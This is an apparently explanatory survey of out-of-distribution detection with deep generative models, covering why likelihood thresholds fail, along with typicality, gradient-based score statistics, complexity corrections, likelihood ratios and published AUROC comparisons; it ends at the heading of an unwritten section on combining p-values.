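# Out-of-distribution detection with generative models: combining tests, training detectors on likelihood statistics, and ensembling

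## Why a likelihood threshold fails

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the same source as a model's training data. Inputs from that source are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution, or outliers. The task matters because a neural network returns an output for any input, and that output can be confidently wrong when the input looks nothing like the training data. Detection is also useful in itself, and *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) mentions credit card fraud and patient monitoring as examples.

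In many of these settings, nobody can list the outliers in advance, and the detector has to classify inputs one at a time. This makes generative models attractive, because they learn the distribution of the training data without labels. Most kinds can then give a new input's probability density under the model, called its likelihood.

### What the models report

An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN puts the pixels in a fixed order, predicts each one from those before it, and adds up the results: log p(x) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). The figure is exact. A normalizing flow such as RealNVP or Glow also gives an exact figure, by a different route. It learns an invertible map f from images to a latent space where the density is a standard Gaussian, and reports

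log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The last part, the volume term, accounts for how much f stretches space around x.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image into a latent code z and reconstructs the image from it. Its exact likelihood is intractable, so papers use a lower bound, which measures how well the code reconstructs the image, minus a penalty for how far the code is from a fixed prior. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that a fixed procedure adds in many steps. It also provides a lower bound, which is a sum with one term for each noise level. Papers on images usually convert all of these values to bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more likely image.

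### Bishop's rule

In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Christopher Bishop (1994) proposed using a density model of the training inputs to decide when to trust a network. As Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) describe the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, the network should not predict where the density is low, because it probably saw too few examples there. This likelihood threshold flags an input x when log p(x) < k, so it never flags an input for having too high a likelihood.

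To choose k, one holds out some in-distribution data when training the generative model. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) describes setting k on such held-out data to reach a desired false alarm rate, the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags. With 1,000 held-out images and a target of 5%, k is set just above the 50th lowest log-likelihood.

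A statistic is any single number computed from an input with the trained model, such as the log-likelihood. We can also use the held-out set to convert a statistic into a p-value, the probability that an in-distribution input gives a value at least as extreme as the one observed. If 30 of the 1,000 held-out images have a log-likelihood as low as a new image's, the new image's p-value is about 0.03.

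The detection score is the final number that a detector compares with the threshold. The usual measure of its quality is the AUROC, the probability that a random outlier gets a more suspicious score than a random in-distribution input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rate in-distribution inputs as more suspicious than outliers.

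Researchers typically measure this by training on one dataset and borrowing outliers from another. Outliers that resemble the training data are near-OOD, as CIFAR-100 is for a CIFAR-10 model. Outliers that plainly differ, such as SVHN, are far-OOD. These datasets recur throughout the literature:

- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32×32 pixels, ten classes.
- CIFAR-100: photographs of the same size and style, in 100 classes.
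- SVHN: colour pictures of house numbers, 32×32 pixels.
- ImageNet: a large and varied collection of photographs, often shrunk to 32×32 or 64×64.
- CelebA: photographs of celebrities' faces.
- MNIST: greyscale handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels.
- FashionMNIST: greyscale thumbnails of clothing, 28×28 pixels.
- NotMNIST: letters in assorted typefaces, in MNIST's format.
- Omniglot: handwritten characters from many alphabets.

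### House numbers more likely than photographs

In 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10 and measured the likelihood it assigned to images it had never seen. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the SVHN house numbers averaged 2.389, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the average SVHN image's log-likelihood was about 3,300 bits higher. The histograms showed the whole SVHN set shifted upward, so a few outliers did not cause the difference.

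The same reversal appeared with other pairs of datasets. A Glow trained on FashionMNIST gave MNIST digits a higher likelihood than clothing (1.833 against 2.958 bits per dimension). One trained on CelebA gave SVHN a higher likelihood than CelebA, and one trained on ImageNet gave SVHN a much higher likelihood than ImageNet and both CIFAR sets a slightly higher one. PixelCNN and a VAE showed the reversal too. However, a Glow trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood. Stopping training early would not have prevented the reversal, since the likelihood curves for CIFAR-10 and SVHN never cross.

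The rule therefore does far worse than chance on this pair of datasets. Choi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.075 for a single Glow, which means that a random house number gets a higher likelihood than a random photograph more than nine times out of ten. Reversing the rule doesn't work either, because uniform random noise gets a very low likelihood and the reversed rule would accept it.

A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of a Gaussian term and a volume term, so one of them might explain the failure. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as it should be, but the volume term more than made up the difference. However, when Nalisnick and colleagues changed Glow so that the volume term was the same for every input, SVHN still received higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10.

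### Typical sets

The model's likelihoods may be correct, and thresholding them may be the wrong test. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argue in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that a high-dimensional distribution puts nearly all its probability in a region called the typical set, which need not contain the points of highest density.

The point with the highest density can be far from almost every sample. For example, a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, has a log-density equal to a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, so its density is highest at the origin. For a random draw, ‖x‖² is a sum of 784 squared standard normal variables, with mean 784 and standard deviation about 40, so draws land close to distance √784 = 28 from the origin. The density at the origin is about e³⁹² ≈ 10¹⁷⁰ times higher than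 at a typical draw. But a ball of radius 14 around the origin has 2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10²³⁶ times less volume than a ball of radius 28. The higher density cannot make up for the smaller volume, so in practice no draw will land in the inner ball.

The remedy is to flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low. The typicality statistic is the absolute difference between an input's log-likelihood and the average log-likelihood of in-distribution data. In the Gaussian example it equals ½|784 − ‖x‖²|, which is 392 at the origin and under 20 for about two-thirds of samples from the Gaussian.

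Deep generative models can also assign high density to images they never generate. For a FashionMNIST model, the all-black image had the highest density of any input tested, yet the model never generates it. Similarly, a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 doesn't generate anything like a house number.

If Glow's latent vectors followed a standard Gaussian, CIFAR-10 photographs would lie about √3072 ≈ 55.4 from the origin, but Choi and colleagues found that CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA all lay on shells with mean radii between 42 and 54. When they used distance from the theoretical shell as the detection score, the AUROC was 0.744 on SVHN but 0.229 on CelebA and 0.123 on ImageNet. Nalisnick and colleagues also report that their own statistic fails under a Glow trained on CelebA, because the log-likelihoods of CelebA and both CIFAR sets peak at nearly the same value.

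Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object to defining outliers as points outside the typical set. For a long sequence of biased coin flips, each with a 75% chance of a one, the typical set contains sequences with about 75% ones. It leaves out the all-ones sequence, although that is the most probable sequence. Replacing any member of the set with the all-ones sequence gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable. The typical set is therefore not the only small set that holds nearly all the probability, and it is unclear why outliers should be defined by that set rather than another.

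They also object that the typical-set account requires images of house numbers to be possible, though extremely rare, draws from the CIFAR-10 source. If the two sources overlap like that, no detector can separate them perfectly, and a worse model may make a better detector. To demonstrate this, they treated a pretrained Glow as the true source and briefly trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted the samples worse than the first (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but separated them from CelebA better (AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96). This result is awkward for the typical-set account but doesn't refute it, since nobody can inspect the true source of CIFAR-10 to check for overlap.

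### The pull of simple images

There is much firmer evidence that simpler images get higher likelihoods. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) averaged images of random noise over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels, then scaled them back to full size. At 32, the image is a single flat colour. Likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose as the blocks grew, with nothing else changing. Across their datasets, the correlation between likelihood and the size of the losslessly compressed image was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10, so ranking the images from smallest to largest PNG file would give almost the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest likelihood.

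The AUROC of the plain likelihood, again for models trained on CIFAR-10, follows the same order. PixelCNN++ is a refined PixelCNN.

| Source of outliers | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| Flat colours | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.526 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.599 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.624 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The CIFAR-100 figure is even weaker than it looks, because Serrà and colleagues used CIFAR-10's training photographs as the in-distribution set. Against that set, CIFAR-10's own test photographs already score 0.564 with Glow, so the likelihood hardly distinguishes CIFAR-100 from unseen CIFAR-10 photographs.

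Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) showed why outliers can receive higher likelihoods than training data in flows with a Gaussian latent space and a constant volume term. They expanded the log-likelihood to second order around a mean x₀ that the two datasets roughly share. The expected log-likelihood of outliers q then exceeds that of training data p* by about ½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p*)], where Σ is each dataset's covariance. The curvature is negative for these flows, so the dataset with less variance has the higher expected log-likelihood whatever the model's parameters. Summed over pixel positions, SVHN's variance in the three colour channels is 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. As the derivation predicts, greying an image, which shrinks its variance, raises its likelihood. The derivation does not cover ordinary flows, whose volume term varies.

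Kirichenko and colleagues examined the coupling layers in normalizing flows. A coupling layer leaves some pixels unchanged and transforms the others as (x + t)·exp(s), where a small network computes the shift t and the scale s from the unchanged pixels. The volume term is the sum of the s values, so training pushes s up. But a large s also magnifies the latent values, which lowers their likelihood under the Gaussian unless −t is close to x. The layer therefore produces a high likelihood whenever it can predict the transformed pixels from their neighbours, and neighbouring pixels are similar in almost any picture. A RealNVP trained only on clothing filled in handwritten digits accurately, most easily in flat areas and plain backgrounds. It had learned local texture, which is very little help in determining whether a picture shows clothing or a digit.

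*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity strongly affects the likelihood bound of diffusion models too, in the contributions from low noise levels. Both that paper and Serrà and colleagues address this by correcting the likelihood for complexity.

### Estimation error

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the model. One would not expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 source even with infinitely many tries, so the true density there should be zero, and any density the model places there is a mistake. They use arithmetic to explain how a good model could make such a glaring mistake.

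Suppose the true source gives equal probability to a million images, and there are 10,000 outliers with probability zero. Suppose also that the model assigns 1% of its probability to the outliers, spread evenly. The probability of each genuine image drops from 10⁻⁶ to 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, while that of each outlier rises to 0.01/10,000 = 10⁻⁶, so every outlier is now more likely than every genuine image. Yet the average log-likelihood of genuine data falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255, and 99 samples in 100 still look right. With just 100 outliers, assigning them 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the log-likelihood changes by only 0.0001, so a researcher who checked the model's samples or test likelihood would not notice the problem.

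This explains why the model never generates the images to which it assigns such high likelihoods, the fact that the typical-set argument relies on. The explanation holds only if the outliers fill a much smaller volume than the training data. That is plausible for smooth images, because far more pixel combinations make a texture than a smooth surface, but nobody has measured it for these datasets.

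Kirichenko and colleagues could train a flow to give one dataset high likelihood and another low when they trained it explicitly to do so. Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++ and found no loss of likelihood on the training distribution. These architectures can therefore avoid the fault on a given pair of datasets, but ordinary maximum-likelihood training does not find the solutions that do. On balance, estimation error seems the simpler explanation, and the models' tendency to give simple images high likelihood describes where that error occurs. This explanation still assumes that the sources do not overlap, which its proponents admit is untestable.

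Someone building a detector often doesn't need to settle the dispute over whether typical sets explain why likelihood thresholds fail. The typicality statistic will flag outliers if the model gives them an unusually high or low likelihood, even if it does so by mistake.

### No test wins against every outlier

Zhang and colleagues prove that, even with a perfect model, any statistic computed from a single input does no better than guessing against some outlier distributions. The proof requires only that different inputs can share the same value of the statistic. Rearranging probability among inputs that share a value changes the distribution of inputs but not the distribution of the statistic. At every threshold, the detector therefore flags outliers at exactly its false alarm rate, so the AUROC is 0.5.

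Their example is a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, where the density depends only on distance from the centre. Flipping the sign of the second coordinate of every point in the upper-left and lower-right quadrants empties half the plane. The change is obvious in a plot, but every point keeps its distance from the centre and hence its likelihood. The typicality statistic fails as well, because it is computed from the likelihood alone.

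Every workaround therefore depends on an assumption about which kind of outlier will appear. Bishop's rule is designed for inputs with low likelihood, and the typicality statistic for inputs with unusual likelihood, whether low or high. A ratio of two models' likelihoods is the best possible test if the second model describes the outliers correctly, but has no such guarantee otherwise. The common workarounds (combining several tests, training a detector on several statistics, comparing several models) rely less on any single assumption. An outlier source can evade two statistics at once only if it matches the training data on both jointly, which is a stricter condition than matching on either. The theorem still applies, since the combined detection score is a single number. At a fixed overall false alarm rate, each test also gets a smaller allowance, so an outlier that only one test can detect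 becomes harder to catch.

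## Choosing which statistics to compute

One trained model yields many different statistics, and an outlier may look ordinary on one of them and extreme on another. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show this with a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, whose density is highest at the origin. Random draws lie at a distance of about 10 from the origin, so the origin's distance of 0 is extreme. Its largest coordinate, also 0, is extreme because the probability that a random draw has no positive coordinates is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But its first coordinate, 0, is in the middle of the range for random draws, so a detector that measured only that coordinate would not flag the origin.

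Morningstar and colleagues also looked for a way to rank statistics using in-distribution data alone. They derived a bound on how often in-distribution inputs would look atypical and estimated it for each candidate statistic, but the estimates for several candidates were indistinguishable. The choice therefore depends on what each statistic responds to and how much computation it takes.

### Likelihood and typicality

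Computing the log-likelihood, or the bound used in its place, takes one evaluation of the model. Generative adversarial networks provide neither because they produce samples without a density. Outliers can have a higher or lower log-likelihood than in-distribution data. For example, a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher log-likelihoods to images of house numbers and lower ones to random noise.

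The typicality statistic, |log p(x) − a|, rises in both cases. Here a is the average log-likelihood of in-distribution data, which one can estimate from the training set or from images that the model generates. In preliminary experiments for their paper on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues got markedly better detection when they estimated a from the training set. Once a is known, computing the statistic takes one more subtraction than computing the likelihood.

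A typicality test fails when the outliers' typical set lies inside the model's. A model with higher entropy has a larger typical set, so it leaves more room for such outliers.

### Gradients in the parameters

The gradient g(x) = ∇_θ log p_θ(x) has one entry for each model parameter and shows how the parameters would move if training continued on x. At the end of maximum-likelihood training, the gradients of the training inputs average to about zero. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) draws an analogy with linear regression, where adding an outlier to the data moves the fitted line more than adding an ordinary point does. An outlier should therefore have a large gradient.

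The simplest measure of its size is the gradient norm, ‖g(x)‖. The score statistic, which the statistician C. R. Rao introduced in 1948, also accounts for how large each entry usually is:

S(x) = g(x)ᵀ I⁻¹ g(x), where I = E[g gᵀ] is the Fisher information matrix.

In *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) chose the score test from four classical tests because the other three require refitting the model to each new input. They tried to approximate two of those three with a few optimisation steps, but the updates were too unstable to use.

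The full Fisher matrix is out of reach for a deep model. With 10 million parameters it would have 10¹⁴ entries, and it may have no inverse. Replacing it with the identity matrix turns the score statistic into the squared gradient norm. A better replacement keeps only the diagonal:

S(x) = Σⱼ gⱼ(x)² / (dⱼ + 10⁻⁸), where dⱼ is the average of gⱼ² over the training set.

Suppose a model has two parameters with d₁ = 10,000 and d₂ = 0.01. An ordinary input with gradient (100, 0.1) has a squared norm of 10,000.01 and a score statistic of 2. An outlier with gradient (100, 1) has nearly the same squared norm, 10,001, but a score statistic of 101. Dauncey and colleagues found a similar imbalance in Glow and a diffusion model, where gradient norms differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so a few layers dominate the overall norm. Their detector uses a separate norm for each layer.

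Both statistics work with any differentiable model. They require one gradient per input, and the diagonal also requires a gradient for every training example. Standard software sums the gradients within a batch, so Bergamin and colleagues processed the images one at a time. They mention that the BackPACK library returns separate gradients for a whole batch.

They measured these AUROCs for single images:

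| Model | Training data | Outliers | Log-likelihood | Typicality | Gradient norm | Score statistic (diagonal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Hierarchical VAE | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
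| Hierarchical VAE | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

On a hierarchical VAE, which has several levels of latent code, the gradient norm beats the score statistic in some comparisons. But when the VAE is trained on SVHN, outliers have smaller gradients than in-distribution data, and the gradient norm's AUROC falls to 0.10. The diagonal matrix prevents this failure, so it is the safer default.

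The score statistic's performance can also change a lot during training. Two checkpoints of another Glow had nearly the same test likelihood, but the score statistic's AUROC on SVHN was 0.79 at one and 0.69 at the other. The AUROC for typicality only changed from 0.87 to 0.85. A published AUROC for the score statistic is therefore a rough guide to the AUROC it will have on a newly trained model.

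### The parts of a likelihood

The two terms of a flow's log-likelihood can each serve as a statistic. They are the latent density, log p_z(f(x)), and the log-determinant, log |det ∂f/∂x| (the volume term). The two parts of a VAE's bound, the rate and the distortion, can be used the same way. The rate, KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), is the divergence between the distribution of codes for the image and the fixed prior. The distortion, −E_q[log p(x|z)], is the error in reconstructing the image from its code. The bound equals −(rate + distortion).

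Morningstar and colleagues argue that the rate and distortion may be more informative than the bound they add up to. If an outlier's rate is 20 higher than usual and its distortion is 20 lower, the bound does not change, but the rate and distortion both look unusual.

These statistics require no extra computation, since the model already computes them to get the likelihood. However, they exist only for certain kinds of model, and PixelCNN, for example, has no latent code from which to compute them. Their values on out-of-distribution data can also be either unusually high or unusually low. Under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, images of house numbers lower the latent density and raise the log-determinant. A detector therefore has to check for deviations in both directions, for instance by measuring how far each statistic is from its in-distribution average.

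For VAEs, Morningstar and colleagues also use the entropy of the code distribution and its cross-entropy with the prior. The rate is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, so any two of the three determine the third.

### Correcting for simplicity

Simple images get high likelihoods, so another approach is to subtract the effect of simplicity. Serrà and colleagues compress the image with a lossless program such as PNG, JPEG2000 or FLIF and compute

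−log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where L(x) is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. Higher values are more suspicious. Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 5.5 as a compressed file, while a house number takes 2.4 and 3.6. The photograph gets −2.0 and the house number gets −1.2, so the house number is now the more suspicious of the two, although its likelihood is higher.

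This amounts to a likelihood ratio. A compressor that needs L bits to encode an image implicitly assigns that image a probability of 2⁻ᴸ, so the compressor can stand in for a general model of all images. A positive value means the general compressor describes the image in fewer bits than the trained model does.

The correction works best when the outliers are much simpler than the training data. With FLIF as the compressor and Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950 and on CelebA from 0.621 to 0.863. The AUROC on flat colours and MNIST rose from almost 0 to 1.000. CIFAR-100 rose from 0.582 to 0.736, but CIFAR-10's test photographs also rose, to 0.618, so part of the CIFAR-100 score reflects the difference between seen and unseen images. With PixelCNN++, CIFAR-100 reached only 0.535, and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, fell from 0.642 to 0.589.

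Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a second generative model to play the compressor's part. They assume that an input consists of a background, whose statistics are common to many sources, and a semantic part that is specific to the training data. Their statistic is

log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x),

where p_θ₀ is a background model with the same architecture. Its training data is the original data with noise: a random 10–20% of the pixels or letters change to another value, which destroys the semantic part. If both models handle the background equally well, its contribution cancels. Low values are suspicious.

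Suppose the main model gives the background of a clothing image a log-likelihood of −100 and the garment −900, while the background model gives them −100 and −1,100. The log-likelihood ratio is −1,000 − (−1,200) = 200. For a digit, both models might give −150 for the background and −500 for the strokes, so the ratio is 0. The digit has a higher log-likelihood than the clothing image under the main model, −650 against −1,000, but a lower ratio. Ren and colleagues likewise found that the ratios for real images were mostly positive for clothing and close to zero for digits.

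They developed the method for DNA, to recognise bacteria that were unknown when the model was trained. The likelihood of a DNA sequence depended heavily on its proportion of the letters G and C, which is a poor indicator of whether the species is new. On sequences of 250 letters, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

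The background model needs tuning, and Ren and colleagues tuned it with other outliers: NotMNIST letters for FashionMNIST, greyscale photographs for CIFAR-10, and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the DNA model. The ratio's performance also depends on the kind of generative model. In *Resultant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the ratio to a VAE and got an AUROC of 0.298 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, barely above the plain likelihood's 0.249.

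The candidates compare as follows:

| Statistic | Effect of outliers | Work for each input | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Up or down | One evaluation | Any with a likelihood or bound |
| Typicality | Up | One evaluation | Any with a likelihood or bound |
| Gradient norm | Usually up, sometimes down | One gradient | Any differentiable model |
| Score statistic (diagonal) | Usually up | One gradient, after a pass over the training set | Any differentiable model |
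| Latent density, log-determinant | Up or down | None beyond the likelihood | Flows |
| Rate, distortion | Up or down | None beyond the bound | VAEs |
| Likelihood corrected by file size | Up | One evaluation and one compression | Any with a likelihood, if a lossless compressor exists for the data |
| Ratio to a background model | Down | Two evaluations, after training a second model | Any with a likelihood or bound |

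### How the data are represented

A density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on how one measures volume. If an invertible map T turns x into t = T(x), then

log p(t) = log p(x) − log |det ∂T/∂x|.

Where T stretches space, the same probability spreads over more volume and the density falls.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that likelihood and typicality can fail even with a perfect model, because density depends on how the data are represented. For example, if x has density e⁻ˣ for x > 0, the density at x = 10 is 0.000045, so a likelihood threshold would flag that value. The variable t = 1 − e⁻ˣ carries the same information but is uniform between 0 and 1, so every value has a density of 1. No likelihood threshold can separate these values, and the typicality statistic is always zero.

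A similar map exists for any strictly positive density on a convex region, in any number of dimensions. Other maps can give the points almost any ranking. Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a detector's results should not depend on the representation. Density-based methods violate this principle, so they rely on an unstated assumption that the chosen representation is the right one.

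Even an ordinary change of colour format can reverse which of two images looks more suspicious. Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red-green-blue (RGB) values to hue, saturation and value (HSV), and used the formula above to calculate the change in likelihood, which ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. That spread of 1.58 bits is larger than the gap of 1.07 bits between the average CIFAR-10 and SVHN images under Glow.

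The argument applies to densities, but PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, and an invertible recoding of those values would leave the probabilities unchanged. PixelCNN++ still assigns higher probabilities to images of house numbers than to photographs, so the choice of representation cannot fully explain the failure.

The gradient in the parameters is unaffected because the term log |det ∂T/∂x| depends on the image and the map but not on θ. Differentiating with respect to θ removes it:

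∇_θ log p_θ(t) = ∇_θ log p_θ(x).

Dauncey and colleagues prove this, along with a similar result for the bounds of VAEs. The result holds for a single model expressed in two coordinate systems. A network trained from scratch on HSV images would be a different model with different gradients. Dauncey and colleagues also caution that the gradient still depends on the network's built-in assumptions about which images are similar.

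Some of the other statistics also do not depend on the representation. In a flow, the latent vector is the same in either representation, so the latent density is unchanged and only the log-determinant differs. In a ratio of two likelihoods, the extra term cancels. However, Ren and colleagues train their background model on images with some pixels replaced by uniformly random values, and what counts as uniform depends on the colour format, so their ratio still depends on it. File size also depends on the format.

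The gradient norm has a similar weakness, since it depends on the units of the parameters. Measuring a parameter in units ten times smaller divides its gradient by ten and dⱼ by 100. The diagonal score statistic therefore stays the same, apart from the effect of the tiny constant in its denominator.

### Two Gaussian cases

To explain why they use both typicality and the score statistic, Bergamin and colleagues work through two cases with a simple model. The in-distribution data come from a standard Gaussian in D dimensions, and the only parameters are the coordinates of its mean, which the model has learned correctly. The gradient for an input x is then x itself, and the Fisher matrix is the identity. For n inputs from the same source, the statistics are

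score statistic = ‖x₁ + … + xₙ‖²

typicality = |(‖x₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ‖²)/(2n) − D/2|.

With D = 1000, we can draw two outliers from a positive-only Gaussian by taking the absolute value of every coordinate in two ordinary Gaussian draws. This does not change ‖x‖, so typicality has exactly the same distribution for the outliers as for in-distribution inputs and cannot detect the outliers.

The score statistic can distinguish the outliers from in-distribution inputs, because positive coordinates do not cancel when the two inputs are added. For in-distribution inputs, it averages 2D = 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 89. For the outliers, it averages 2D + 2Dμ² ≈ 3,273, where μ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 is the mean of a positive-only coordinate. This is more than 14 standard deviations above the in-distribution average.

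A single input at the origin has a score statistic of 0, whereas in-distribution inputs average 1,000. A test that flags only high values therefore ranks 0 as the least anomalous value possible. The typicality statistic is |0 − 500| = 500 at the origin but below 23 for about two-thirds of in-distribution inputs, so a typicality test easily flags the origin.

The first case works only with two or more inputs. For a single input, the score statistic is ‖x‖² and typicality is ½|‖x‖² − 1000|, so typicality is a two-sided version of the score statistic. Both depend only on ‖x‖², so neither detects a single positive-only input, even though an ordinary draw has all 1,000 coordinates positive with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

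The example therefore doesn't show that the two statistics complement each other on single inputs. They can in a deep model, because the likelihood doesn't determine the millions of entries in the gradient, but whether they do needs to be checked for each model.

### Checking for redundancy

The check needs only the held-out set. Compute each statistic for every held-out input, replace the values with their ranks, and correlate the ranks for each pair of statistics. Ranks are better than raw values here because a few enormous gradients could otherwise dominate the result. With n inputs and no ties, the rank correlation is

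ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between an input's two ranks. If five inputs rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one statistic and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on another, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value near 1 or −1 means that the second statistic adds little on ordinary data.

Bergamin and colleagues found an ordinary correlation of −0.014 between typicality and the score statistic, using a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST. A correlation this close to zero is encouraging but does not prove independence. In the Gaussian example with one input, the correlation is also close to zero, even though the score statistic completely determines typicality. This is because typicality falls as ‖x‖² approaches 1,000 and then rises again, and the two trends cancel in the correlation.

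Including the log-likelihood itself in the comparison can catch such cases. In the Gaussian example, its rank correlation with the score statistic is exactly −1, which reveals the redundancy. A scatter plot would show it as a V shape.

We cannot tell from held-out data whether two statistics miss the same outliers. Both might fail on SVHN even if they are uncorrelated on the held-out data, or they might respond differently to SVHN even if they are correlated.

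### When a correction improves on the likelihood

Many statistics that fix the well-known failures of the plain likelihood do worse than the likelihood where it already works. Li and colleagues tested a ratio between levels of a hierarchical VAE. It reached an AUROC of 0.942 with CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, but only 0.347 with the datasets swapped. The likelihood of an ordinary VAE reached 0.999 in the swapped case.

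They therefore propose a criterion. For a detection score S that is higher for in-distribution inputs, define the gap and the advantage over the likelihood as

G(S) = E_in[S(x)] − E_out[S(x)]

A(S) = G(S) − G(log p).

The new detection score passes if A(S) ≥ 0. If the score adds a correction c(x) to the log-likelihood, the advantage A(S) is E_in[c] − E_out[c], so the correction must be at least as high on average for in-distribution inputs as for outliers. File size passes this test when the outliers are simpler than the training data and fails when they are more complex.

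The criterion is useful for checking the sign of a correction, but it doesn't determine the AUROC. Doubling the log-likelihood doubles the gap but leaves every ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Adding the PNG file size to the log-likelihood has a negative advantage when SVHN is the training data and CIFAR-10 supplies the outliers, yet the AUROC only drops from 0.999 to 0.993. The criterion also depends on the source of outliers, so nobody can verify it in advance for an unknown source.

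Li and colleagues designed a detector for VAEs, called Resultant, to meet the criterion. It changes the bound in two ways.

The post-hoc prior replaces the fixed prior in the rate. It is a second model, fitted to the latent codes of the training images after the VAE is trained. Outliers' codes may fall well within the broad fixed prior but far from the codes of training images.

The complexity term compares how hard an image is to compress with a reference level for the training data. It uses singular value decomposition, which approximates an image by adding up simple patterns, and counts the number n needed to reach a fixed accuracy. With a reference count of n₀,

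C(x) = n/n₀ if n < n₀, and 2 − n/n₀ otherwise.

With n₀ = 20, an image that needs 20 patterns gets 1, and images that need 10 or 30 get 0.5. Unlike Serrà and colleagues' correction, this penalises images that are too complex as well as those that are too simple. Resultant multiplies C(x) by a constant, so that it has the same average size as the modified bound on in-distribution data, and then adds the two.

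These are the AUROCs they report for VAEs:

| Training data | Outliers | Likelihood | PNG correction | Background ratio | Post-hoc prior only | Complexity term only | Resultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.235 | 0.990 | 0.961 | 0.897 | 0.341 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.249 | 0.757 | 0.298 | 0.396 | 0.878 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.077 | 0.732 | 0.246 | 0.244 | 0.818 | 0.883 |
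| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.278 | 0.759 | 0.678 | 0.695 | 0.733 | 0.756 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.572 | 0.507 | 0.703 | 0.709 | 0.690 | 0.712 |

Resultant matches or beats the likelihood on every row, and each of its two parts helps where the other is weak. The post-hoc prior contributes most of the gain on FashionMNIST, and the complexity term contributes most of it on SVHN. The likelihood does worse than chance on four of the six rows. The simpler PNG correction does about as well as Resultant on two of those four, but it drops to chance when the outliers come from CelebA.

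The claim that Resultant always satisfies the criterion depends on the outliers having codes far from those of the training images and complexity different from the reference level. When these conditions hold only weakly, the gain is small. For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, Resultant raised the AUROC on traffic signs from 0.395 to 0.530, which is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

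## Combining tests through their p-values

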